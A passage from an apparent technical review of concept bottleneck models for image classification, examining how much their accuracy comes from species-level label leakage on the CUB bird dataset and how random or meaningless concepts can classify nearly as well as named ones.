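Koh and colleagues considered the workers' labels too noisy to use directly, since one worker might call a belly red and another rufous (reddish brown). They instead took a majority vote on each attribute within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled "black wing", every crow gets that label, even one whose wings are hidden. They acknowledged that this ignores hidden parts and differences between sexes and ages. For example, if most photographs of a species show red males, its brown females are also labelled red. After the vote, they dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

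Each species now has one fixed list of 112 attributes, and no two species have the same list. A model that recognises a Blue Jay can therefore get all 112 concepts right by reproducing the Blue Jay list, without using the crown, wings or tail. Even a model that misidentifies some birds can score highly this way. If it names the right species for 80% of the photographs, and its wrong guesses differ from the right species in 17 attributes on average, its concept accuracy is 97%. Koh and colleagues' joint CBM had almost exactly the same species and concept accuracies. It could have looked up its concepts from the species, although these figures don't show that it did.

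*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species lists with the workers' original labels for the same 112 attributes. The lists and labels agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, so a typical photograph has about 20 labels that differ from its species list. In almost two thirds of these cases, the worker marked an attribute that the list leaves out. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same overall agreement, 82.5%. For 17 attributes, it also checked the photographs of species whose lists include the attribute, and the workers had marked it in only 57.5% of them.

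CBMs and CEMs get about 95%, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can only get far above 82% by predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. This conclusion is probably too strong, because some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes that the vote corrected, and a model that identified every visible feature correctly would agree with the list in those cases. Keeping only the labels that workers were certain about raises agreement to just 84%, but workers can be certain of a wrong label, such as red for a rufous belly.

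In the same study, CBMs trained on the workers' labels agreed with those labels on 80% of test pairs. They agreed with the species lists on 84%, although they had never been trained on those lists. This result is also hard to interpret, because training may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, or the models may have learned to recognise species anyway.

### How much the attributes reveal about the species

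Saralajew and colleagues then measured how well the true concepts predict the species by giving classifiers only the workers' labels for each photograph. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Leaving out labels that workers were unsure about did not improve accuracy. The species lists can't be used for this test because each list is unique to its species, so accuracy would be 100%.

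Widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%, so more than 30 points must come from information that the workers' labels don't contain. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a worker can only tick "curved beak", while a network can detect how curved the beak is. The workers' mistakes also reduce the accuracy of any classifier that relies on their labels. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a rough reference range rather than a ceiling.

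Some of the accuracy may also have nothing to do with concepts. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. Koh and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its training data may have included some of the test photographs.

### Recovering the answer from the scores

If a model's answer depends only on its concept scores, it should be possible to predict the answer from those scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to do this for a joint CBM and a CEM. One probe received the exact scores and another the scores rounded to "present" or "absent". For the CEM, a third received the concept vectors. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

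| Concept labels in training | Model | Model's own answer | Probe on exact scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species lists | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Species lists | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |

The CEM is 7.2 points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores when the CEM learns from species lists, and 15.3 points more accurate when it learns from per-photograph labels. The probe trained on the vectors closes most or all of the gap. The information missing from the scores is therefore in the vectors, which the explanation does not show to users.

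The CBM's gap of 3.6 points can't have the same cause, because its label predictor receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that the label predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was trained on finished scores. The CBM's gap roughly shows how far a probe can fall short for such reasons. By that standard, the CEM's gap of 15.3 points is strong evidence of a bypass, and its gap of 7.2 points is weaker evidence.

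The probes on rounded scores also show a limit of hard CBMs, which round their scores to prevent leakage. With species lists, rounding lowers accuracy by less than one point, since a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers is enough to identify a species. With per-photograph labels, rounding lowers the CEM's accuracy to 38.8%, close to the accuracy achievable from the workers' labels. But the CBM still reaches 52.1%, so its yes-or-no answers identify the species better than the workers' answers do.

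To test looking up more directly, Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of the CEM trained on species lists and found the list closest to them. On average, the closest list differed from the scores in 3.9 of the 112 attributes, and it belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time. The workers' labels differ from the right list in about 20 attributes. This comparison is slightly unfair to the workers, because their labels are compared with the right list while the CEM's scores are compared with whichever list is closest. Even so, the CEM's scores look much more like a species list than a description of an individual bird.

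### Limiting what each score can see

To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose parts they could change one at a time. It computes a concept score in three steps:

1. An image network computes a feature vector for each position (u, v) in the photograph.
2. A separate projection for each concept i turns this into a vector z_i(u, v).
3. The model compares z_i(u, v) with a learned vector p_i for the concept. The score is the highest similarity at any position, s_i = max cos(z_i(u, v), p_i).

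The model learned only from concept labels, which here were the species lists. A linear probe then predicted the species from the model's final scores, so it could use only the information in those scores.

The main experiment varied the receptive field, which is the part of the photograph that can affect one feature vector. In a standard ResNet50, this is most or all of the photograph. A BagNet restricts it to a small square, such as 33 by 33 pixels, which is about 2% of a photograph measuring 224 by 224 pixels.

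| Network | Receptive field | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy of the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the picture | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the drop occurs when the input changes from the whole picture to 33-pixel squares, which brings species accuracy close to the 37% that the workers' labels support. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to depend on seeing more than a small patch. But concept accuracy also falls, so some of the loss must come from less accurate concept scores, since nine-pixel squares are often too small to show a shape or a pattern. The networks may also differ in more than their receptive fields, and Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of settings. They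 present the results as evidence about the mechanism, not an exact breakdown of where the accuracy comes from.

They also trained BagNet-33 jointly on concepts and species. This raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Concept ROC-AUC also fell from 0.83 to 0.72, which means the scores separated present from absent concepts less well across thresholds. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, joint training improved species accuracy without reducing concept accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a network that sees the whole bird can serve both goals by recognising the species and inferring its concepts from that. A network limited to small patches recognises species less well, so the two goals may conflict.

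When all concepts shared one projection, concept accuracy fell to 82.5% for ResNet50 and 77.2% for BagNet-33. A single vector cannot point towards both "yellow" and "striped" unless the model makes those two concepts nearly identical.

The other choice is how to compute the score. A standard CBM uses

s_i = ‖w_i‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ_i,

where g is the feature vector of the whole photograph, w_i holds the concept's weights and θ_i is the angle between them. A longer g can raise many scores at once without pointing more towards any particular concept. In a separate experiment with a standard CBM, fixing both lengths at 1 reduced task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 81.6%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the length carries information about the species. Fixing the lengths also squeezes all scores into the range from −1 to 1, however, and that could make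 the label predictor's job harder by itself.

### Whether the wing score depends on the wing

A score can depend on the wrong part of the bird even when it contains little information about the species. Early evidence came from saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and none of those for "leg colour" picked out the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps for different concepts, often with the strongest values at the eyes.

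In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) drew a box around the peak of each such map and checked whether the box contained the right body part. Across eight networks, the standard CBM passed this test in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. In one example, removing the bird's head lowered the probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

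The new model, which compares small regions of the picture with learned prototypes of bird parts, passed in 42% to 71% of cases and classified species at least as well as the older models. A model can therefore be accurate without being poorly grounded. The comparison may favor the new model somewhat, because its maps come from its own prototypes, while the older models' maps come from a separate estimation method.

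Raman and colleagues measured grounding without saliency maps. They call a model local if each concept score depends only on the region that shows the concept. Their tests include two described earlier, the black patches (*locality masking*) and the comparison of ordinary pictures (*locality intervention*). They also measured *locality leakage*, which is how much a concept's score can change when only pixels outside the concept's region change. It is the average over concepts j of max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where g_j(x) is the score for concept j on picture x, and x′ matches x inside that concept's region.

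On synthetic pictures of triangles and squares, every model had perfect accuracy, and the shape in one place could not be predicted from the shape in another. Yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for the deepest ones, so changes elsewhere in the picture could push a score almost from "absent" to "present". Depth affected leakage more than the number of parameters or receptive field size did. These results are worst cases, found by searching for the most damaging change, so they don't show how the scores behave on ordinary pictures.

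Masking is closer to ordinary use. On birds, the standard CBM's scores barely differed between masking the right part and masking an unrelated one. The CEM's scores hardly changed at all, by 0.035 for the right part and 0.034 for an unrelated one. The standard CBM did better on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with objects as concepts, perhaps because a bowl appears among more varied objects than a blue crown does. Masking the right object there changed its scores by 0.144, and masking an unrelated one changed them by 0.095.

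Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs where possible, partly because CEMs had lower locality leakage on the synthetic pictures. The masking results on birds cast doubt on this recommendation, since a concept score that barely changes when the corresponding part is masked is stable but not grounded in that part. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* that label-free CBMs also often rely on unrelated regions. Saralajew and colleagues report that deleting a concept's region left 87% to 90% of its score in those models.

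BagNet-33 allows a more exact test because each of its scores comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species lists (%) | Trained on per-photograph labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
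| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With species lists, the model's scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head. The head is a good guide to the species, and the species determines the whole list. So although BagNet-33's scores contain about as much species information as the workers' labels, much of that information comes from the wrong part of the photograph. Per-photograph labels reduced the problem, but the scores for tails and legs still rarely came from those parts. The test includes only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, so it doesn't measure false detections.

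Saralajew and colleagues also blurred parts of the photographs and measured how far the scores fell for BagNet-33 and the CEM, both trained on species lists.

| Model | Range of scores | Concept's own part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because the models differ in their score scales, image networks and preprocessing. A small drop in a probability can also correspond to a large change inside the model. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.965 halves the logit. The comparison within the CEM's row is more informative, and there blurring the right part had almost the same effect on the scores as blurring an unrelated one. Blurring the right part also changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so the part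 affected the answer even though the scores hardly changed.

BagNet-33's concept scores respond to local evidence, but that evidence is often the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

### A Blue Jay with a yellow crown

Bader and colleagues tested whether a model would detect evidence that contradicts the species list, which blurring can't show because it only removes evidence. They used 38,400 generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary Blue Jay when given such a request, so the researchers generated each picture together with a second one, of a bird that naturally has the new attribute. They kept the two pictures similar in the early steps so that the attribute carried over. A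 vision-language model and human checkers then filtered out the failures.

A model passes if it detects the new attribute and not the old one. The last two rows of the table show simple strategies for comparison, not trained models.

| | New attribute detected (%) | Old attribute correctly absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 54.0 |
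| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 |
| Always copying the species list | 0 | 0 |
| Always answering "absent" | 0 | 100 |

For one Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the CBM returned exactly the list for an ordinary Blue Jay. The CBMs don't always copy the list like this, because the averages would then be 0% in both columns. But overall they did no better than tossing a coin, which would give 50% in both.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time. That slightly understates the CEM's performance, because it was right about the old attribute in 87.2% of the pictures, so it did clearly better than chance across the two columns. Training the independent CBM on per-photograph labels lowered its detection of new attributes to 32.8% and raised its score for old ones to 73.6%, perhaps because it predicted "absent" more often.

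CLIP and similar models, which many label-free CBMs use, had a somewhat different task. They had to choose the right attribute from a group such as crown colours. The best of them chose the new attribute in 46.8% of the pictures, while people chose it in 92.4%.

Generated pictures may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the changed attribute, but they did not confuse the people. The same CBMs had a concept accuracy of about 97% on ordinary CUB photographs.

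### Is correlated evidence a mistake?

A model can reasonably infer the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird, as a birdwatcher would. Training also rewards this, because each photograph is labelled with the traits listed for its species, which can include "red tail" even when the tail is hidden. One could argue that the model is fine and the concept is misnamed, since "belongs to a species that usually has a red tail" would describe many of these scores better.

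Raman and colleagues reject the view that such inferences are a benefit. They prove that a model can predict a concept from s other concepts, used as clues, with an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s. Each clue is present in at least a share β of the pictures, and the concept has the predicted value in at least a share 1 − α of the pictures with that clue. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The formula assumes that the clues occur independently, which bird attributes don't, but it shows how a model could reach 92% concept accuracy without using the relevant part of the picture.

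The main problem is that the explanation becomes circular. "It is a Blue Jay because its crown is blue" does not support the answer if the model inferred the blue crown from the species. A user may also mistake twenty matching attributes for twenty separate observations, when all of them could come from one patch on the head. If the model misreads that patch, all twenty scores can be wrong together, and the explanation will be consistent but describe the wrong bird.

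A birdwatcher who couldn't see the tail can also say that its colour is a guess, but a concept score doesn't show whether the tail was visible. CUB's labels record whether each attribute was visible, so a model could in principle learn to report this. Koh and colleagues used the visibility labels only to make their simulated interventions realistic.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that corrections also become less reliable. If the "curved beak" score really tracks the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a user looks at the beak and corrects the score, the predictor then treats that correction as evidence about the species too. They did not test interventions themselves.

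A model may reasonably infer attributes it can't see, but what it can see should override those inferences. The independent CBM fails this standard because it still reported the old attribute in 48% of Bader and colleagues' pictures, although people could see that it was gone. The CEM reported the old attribute in only 13%, but it missed the new one more than half the time.

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are also less vulnerable to some correlations than to others. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A standard network then misclassified 63% of the birds and the CBMs about 48% to 50%, while the CBMs' concept error was only about 7%. They attribute the CBMs' advantage to the sharing of each concept by several species, which keeps it from being tied to a single background. This sharing doesn't help a model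 separate a species' tail from its head, because the two appear together against any background.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, showed that CBMs can learn to use the right parts of a picture when trained on datasets that clearly link each concept to its visual evidence and in which concepts do not always occur together. More accurate labels for each photograph would link CUB's concepts more clearly to their visual evidence. Varying which concepts occur together is harder with photographs of real birds, because no real Blue Jay has a yellow crown. Generated pictures could supply the missing combinations, but Bader and colleagues used theirs only for testing, so it is not yet known whether training on them would make the scores depend on the right parts.

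## Random concepts that classify as well as named ones

The bird photographs came with imperfect concept labels, but most image collections have none. Many recent CBMs therefore use phrases as concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each picture matches each phrase. These models classify almost as well as ordinary networks, and their explanations read naturally. But several research groups have replaced the phrases with unrelated words, strings of letters or random numbers, and often lost very little accuracy.

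### Phrases as concepts

In the simplest version, each score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the phrase, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the label-free CBM, which extends this idea to networks other than CLIP. The method has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
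2. Filters delete phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or to another phrase, or a poor match for the training pictures.
3. A linear layer learns to turn the network's internal values into concept scores that rise and fall across the training pictures as CLIP's scores do. The method drops any concept for which this fails.
4. A sparse linear label predictor learns the classes, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights for each.

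On CIFAR-100, the procedure produced 824 concepts and 65.1% accuracy, five points below the original network. It checks the scores against CLIP's rather than human labels, so readers can easily mistake good accuracy for evidence that the concepts are right.

### Words drawn from the dictionary

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this on the bird photographs by comparing attributes written by GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five words drawn from the entire English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random ones classified the birds as well as the GPT-3 attributes did. The random phrases' accuracy dropped only slightly with 256 phrases, but sharply with 64.

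A third set combined random colours with the word "wings". Although these phrases are about birds, they did worse than random words when the set was large and better only when it was small. Variety therefore mattered more than relevance in a large set. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP places random phrases at nearly right angles to one another, whereas "red wings" and "yellow wings" lie close together. Their version of CLIP describes a picture with 512 numbers, and 512 directions at right angles to one another preserve all of that information.

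They also developed a search that uses the class labels to pick a small set of phrases. With 32 phrases it reached 60.3% on the birds, compared with 40.6% for 32 phrases sampled uniformly from the same pool. But the search did equally well, at 60.4%, when its pool contained phrases written for the ImageNet classes instead of the 200 bird species. ImageNet includes many birds, so that pool may also have contained suitable phrases. The search may also find directions that separate the species, with the names of those directions mattering little.

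### Recovering two numbers from two scores

An invented example shows why meaningless concepts can work. Suppose a frozen network represents each photograph with only two internal values, a and b, and one bird has the values (1, 2). We define two "concepts" without considering birds. The first score is a + b, which is 3 for this bird, and the second is a − b, which is −1. We then name them "red wing" and "curved beak".

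A linear label predictor can recover the internal values exactly:

a = (3 + (−1)) / 2 = 1 and b = (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2.

The label predictor can recover the original score without a separate step. If the original network gives "cardinal" 3a + b points, which is 5 for this bird, the label predictor can give the first concept a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. The total is then 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b, the same as the original for every photograph. In the explanation, "red wing" now contributes 6 points and "curved beak" contributes −1, which is faithful to the computation even though the names are invented.

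Almost any two concepts would have worked, unless the second was a multiple of the first, as 2a + 2b is of a + b. Random numbers practically never produce such a pair. A single concept would usually not be enough. For example, a + b can't distinguish (2, 1) from (1, 2), because it is 3 for both.

### From two numbers to thousands

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Take a network with d internal values and any linear classifier with weights w on those values. If k random concepts replace the internal values, the best linear label predictor can imitate the classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

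λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the internal values in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added, and it reaches zero when there are as many concepts as internal values.

With half that many concepts, the bound still allows half of the initial error, but the classifier of Yan and colleagues lost little accuracy with 256 random phrases instead of 512. One likely reason is that a network's internal values don't vary independently. If b is always twice a in our example, the single concept a + b is enough, because it equals 3a and a score of 3 can only come from (1, 2).

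Schmalwasser and colleagues develop this point with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection of a finite set of points into fewer dimensions very probably keeps all the distances between them nearly unchanged. Two photographs that were far apart in the network's internal values therefore remain far apart in their random concept scores. A later version of the lemma covers all the points on a smooth surface. The number of random concepts it requires grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, m, but only with the logarithm of d, the number of internal values, and is larger for strongly curved surfaces. There is evidence that the internal values of trained networks lie near surfaces with m far below d, though this need not hold for every network.

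Preserved distances only show that the information is still there, and a label predictor may have to be quite flexible to use it. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also construct a suitable label predictor explicitly, under three assumptions:

- The internal values a lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, so a = Uz, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and z is a list of m numbers.
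- The original classifier is linear up to its softmax, with weights W.
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, σ is a reversible function and the number of concepts K is at least m.

The label predictor first undoes σ, which gives PUz. With probability 1, the matrix PU loses no information about z, so its pseudoinverse (PU)† recovers z exactly. Multiplying by U restores the internal values, and W then gives the original answer:

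h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)).

When b is twice a, U is (1, 2)/√5 and P is (1, 1), so PU is 3/√5. A score of 3 gives z = √5, so Uz is (1, 2) again.

This argument proves that such a label predictor exists, but training may not find it. Real internal values also lie only roughly in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested the idea on CIFAR-100. They froze CLIP's image network, used fixed random directions as concepts, and trained only a linear label predictor. As they added random concepts, accuracy rose towards that of the same network without a bottleneck. A second linear layer, trained to reconstruct the internal values from the concept scores, became steadily more accurate, as expected from the argument.

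They then compared these models with published kinds of post-hoc CBM, including label-free CBMs and the model from *VLG-CBM*. At the same number of concepts, the published models were only marginally more accurate than random directions. The results on CIFAR-10 and the birds were similar. The published models' accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that their named concepts are meaningful. The concepts may still be meaningful, since a large set of accurate concepts would preserve the information as well as random directions do.

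### Roman law and linear layers

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the same weakness as a fault in the architecture. In a label-free CBM, one matrix W_c turns the internal values f(x) into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into classes. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).

The model can therefore behave like a linear classifier on the original network, as though it had no concept layer.

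*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* trained linear CBMs on 100 ImageNet classes with two irrelevant concept sets. One set contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and the other contained 2,500 random strings, such as "qkfns". Both models classified more than 85% of the images correctly. A linear CBM with relevant concepts reached 88.0%, and a linear classifier without a bottleneck reached 91.3%.

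Even after the two matrices are merged, a model with few concepts still depends on which ones it has, because with K concepts the merged matrix W can respond to at most K independent directions. This is consistent with the sharp fall at 64 random phrases. The bottleneck stops mattering only when there are enough concepts to cover the directions the classes need.

The proposed remedy is to make the concept predictor non-linear by using two linear layers with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between them. With this change, the choice of concepts began to affect accuracy. Random strings lowered it by roughly 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes, and results varied more from one training run to the next.

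*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* overstates the ReLU's effect in concluding that it forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The second layer of the concept predictor and the label predictor are both linear, so the two can still combine into one linear layer. With enough concepts, the model can act as a linear classifier on the layer just before the concept scores. That layer was trained to predict the scores of random strings, and it presumably discards some of the information needed to tell the classes apart, which would explain the lower accuracy. The model was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

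One drawback of the ReLU is that it lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier without a bottleneck raised accuracy to about 85.5%. This could reintroduce leakage, because the imitated classifier uses no concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that such models need further checks.

A second proposal is to detect irrelevant concepts before training. The method takes the 100 phrases that best match a picture, turns their scores into probabilities and computes the entropy, which is low if a few phrases stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all match equally well. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the average entropy on the ImageNet pictures was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The measure was much less reliable with CLIP. On the bird photographs,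 Roman law had a lower entropy (4.42) than real bird attributes (4.46), so it would have been wrongly ranked as more relevant.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Random concepts need numbers, because the label predictor has to combine many of them to reconstruct what it needs. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models only when they use equally few concepts. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor:

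NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1{W_ij ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes and W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, count concepts by their contributions instead of their weights. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that together supply a chosen share τ of the total contribution, averaged over all pictures and classes.

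The goldfinch example from the first section shows the difference. All three concepts have non-zero weights for both species, so the NEC is 3. The contributions in that photograph were as follows.

| Class | Yellow belly | Black wing | Cone-shaped beak | Total | Share of the largest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 92% |
| Crow | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 93% |

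Two concepts supply at least 90% of the total for each class, so for this photograph the NCC is 2 at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.95, the value that De Santis and colleagues use, the NCC is 3. At τ = 1 the two measures are equal if no score is exactly zero.

NCC penalises varied classes less than NEC does. A model might need many concepts to recognise pineapples both peeled on a plate and growing in a field, and NEC counts them all, even though any one picture needs only a few. NEC also limits the whole vocabulary when there are few classes, since three classes with an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total.

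The vocabulary can also distort comparisons in the other direction. At an NEC of 5, the method of Yan and colleagues scored 14.6% on CIFAR-100, half the accuracy of random directions. Its label predictor connects every concept to every class, so at that NEC it had the same five concepts for all 100 classes. The random model could use a different five of its 1,024 directions for each class.

### What a limit of five concepts changes

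Srivastava and colleagues compared random directions with the label-free CBM and their own VLG-CBM at the same NEC. The table gives task accuracy in percent, and the average covers six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Task and frozen network | NEC | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 5 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | Average | 47.2 | 62.2 | 66.5 |
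| Birds, CLIP | 5 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Birds, CLIP | Average | 40.1 | 52.7 | 66.0 |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 5 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| Birds, network trained on birds | Average | 73.4 | 69.1 | 75.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the label-free CBM beats random directions by 27 points when each class is limited to five concepts. The lead shrinks with looser limits. Limiting concepts per class therefore separates named concepts from random ones here, which comparing them at equal bottleneck size largely failed to do.

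The last two rows are less encouraging, because random directions beat the label-free CBM by 15 points at an NEC of 5. The frozen network had already learned to distinguish the 200 species, so its internal values probably group the photographs by species, and a few random directions can pick up those groups. With CLIP's network, random directions reach only 25.4% on the same test. How well sparsity protects against this therefore depends on how well the frozen network already separates the classes.

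Limiting the number of concepts also makes short explanations more faithful to the model's computation. Developers often show users only the five most important concepts, but the model's answer may depend on others. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free CBM's answers changed, compared with 0.12% for their own model, which they had trained at an NEC of 5.

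VLG-CBM appears to perform clearly best on all these tests. With five concepts per species, it comes within one percentage point of the bird network's 76.7% accuracy without a bottleneck. Adding more concepts barely helps, so its concepts seem to contain all the information the classifier needs.

### "Bird pizza"

De Santis and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with VLG-CBM but replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". The model was still nearly as accurate as the network without a bottleneck. Its NCC was about 1.5, meaning that one or two meaningless concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions to a typical class score.

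This comes from the way VLG-CBM gets its concept labels, not from random projections, which need many concepts. A language model first lists candidate concepts for each class. Then Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, checks the training pictures. To save computation, it searches each picture only for the concepts listed for that picture's class. VLG-CBM labels all other concepts absent without checking for them.

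Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for cardinals only, and the detector, responding mostly to the word "bird", finds it in 60% of cardinal photographs. It would also find it in 60% of crow photographs, but crow photographs are never checked for it, so they are all labelled "absent". Every photograph labelled "bird pizza" therefore shows a cardinal. The concept predictor can fit these labels best by recognising cardinals, so its "bird pizza" score becomes a cardinal detector. De Santis and colleagues make the same point about the real phrases, that a concept only ever present for one class is nearly the same thing as the class.

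The species lists in the bird dataset also leak class information, but several species share each attribute, so no single label can identify a species. Limiting the number of concepts doesn't help here, because a single label is enough to identify the class.

The remedy is to search every picture for every concept. In the example, 60% of cardinals and 60% of crows would then have the label "bird pizza", so the label would no longer distinguish them. When De Santis and colleagues searched this way, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random phrases, then rose again as they allowed more concepts per decision. With real phrases, it was 69.1% at an NCC of 5. They estimate that labelling ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

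Real phrases now did only slightly better than random ones when the NCC was low. In another model from the same paper, whose concepts come from the network itself, the lead was clearer at an NCC of 3 to 5 but had almost disappeared at 10. Searching every picture therefore removes the shortcut through the labels but not the other route, in which many scores together reconstruct the network's internal values.

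The concept scores were also weak. On new bird photographs, the fully annotated VLG-CBM predicted the detector's labels with an average ROC-AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and the average for the worst tenth of the concepts was 0.46. Errors in the detector's labels may explain some of this. Still, it is hard to attribute 69.1% species accuracy to concepts that the model can barely predict.

### Why a short list can still leak

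De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts doesn't eliminate leakage, because models with random words are still far more accurate than chance. The random directions in the table above also classify far more accurately than chance, even with only five per class.

Random concepts can classify well partly because training selects among them. There are about nine trillion ways to choose five directions out of 1,024, and training looks for a combination that happens to suit each class. The limit of five concepts also applies to each class separately, so a model with 100 classes can use up to 500 different scores, and its final answer depends on comparing the totals for all the classes. An explanation that lists only the winning class's five concepts leaves out the scores that gave the other classes lower totals.

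Sparsity also does not limit the information a single score can contain. In the earlier red-wing example, one score was enough to tell two species apart, so even an NEC of 1 would not have prevented the leakage.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends comparing every CBM with a version that uses irrelevant concepts. This control is most useful when both versions use equally few concepts per decision. But a model may beat the control only because its scores follow the classes more closely than random directions do. The original VLG-CBM beat random directions in every row of the table above, yet on the birds it did about as well with concept names like "bird pizza" as with its usual ones.

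## Concept labels borrowed from other datasets and models

The labels for "bird pizza" came from a detector instead of people. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied two common substitutes for human concept labels and found that a score trained on either one can measure something other than the concept it is named for.

If the task's own photographs lack concept labels, a developer can train the concept predictor on a separate dataset that people have already labelled and then apply it to those photographs. But if most of the striped pictures in the borrowed dataset show fabric, the "striped" score may depend on woven textures and be low for a striped bird.

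The other substitute is to have another model label the task's own photographs. That model can be CLIP, a detector such as Grounding DINO or a model that answers questions about images. If it labels every photograph with water as containing a boat, the concept predictor will learn to detect water under the name "boat".

### Applying the true rule to the scores

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both substitutes on Elements, a set of computer-drawn pictures in which every object, such as a red striped square, has a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network on pictures with several objects, froze it and added a layer of concept scores. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes.

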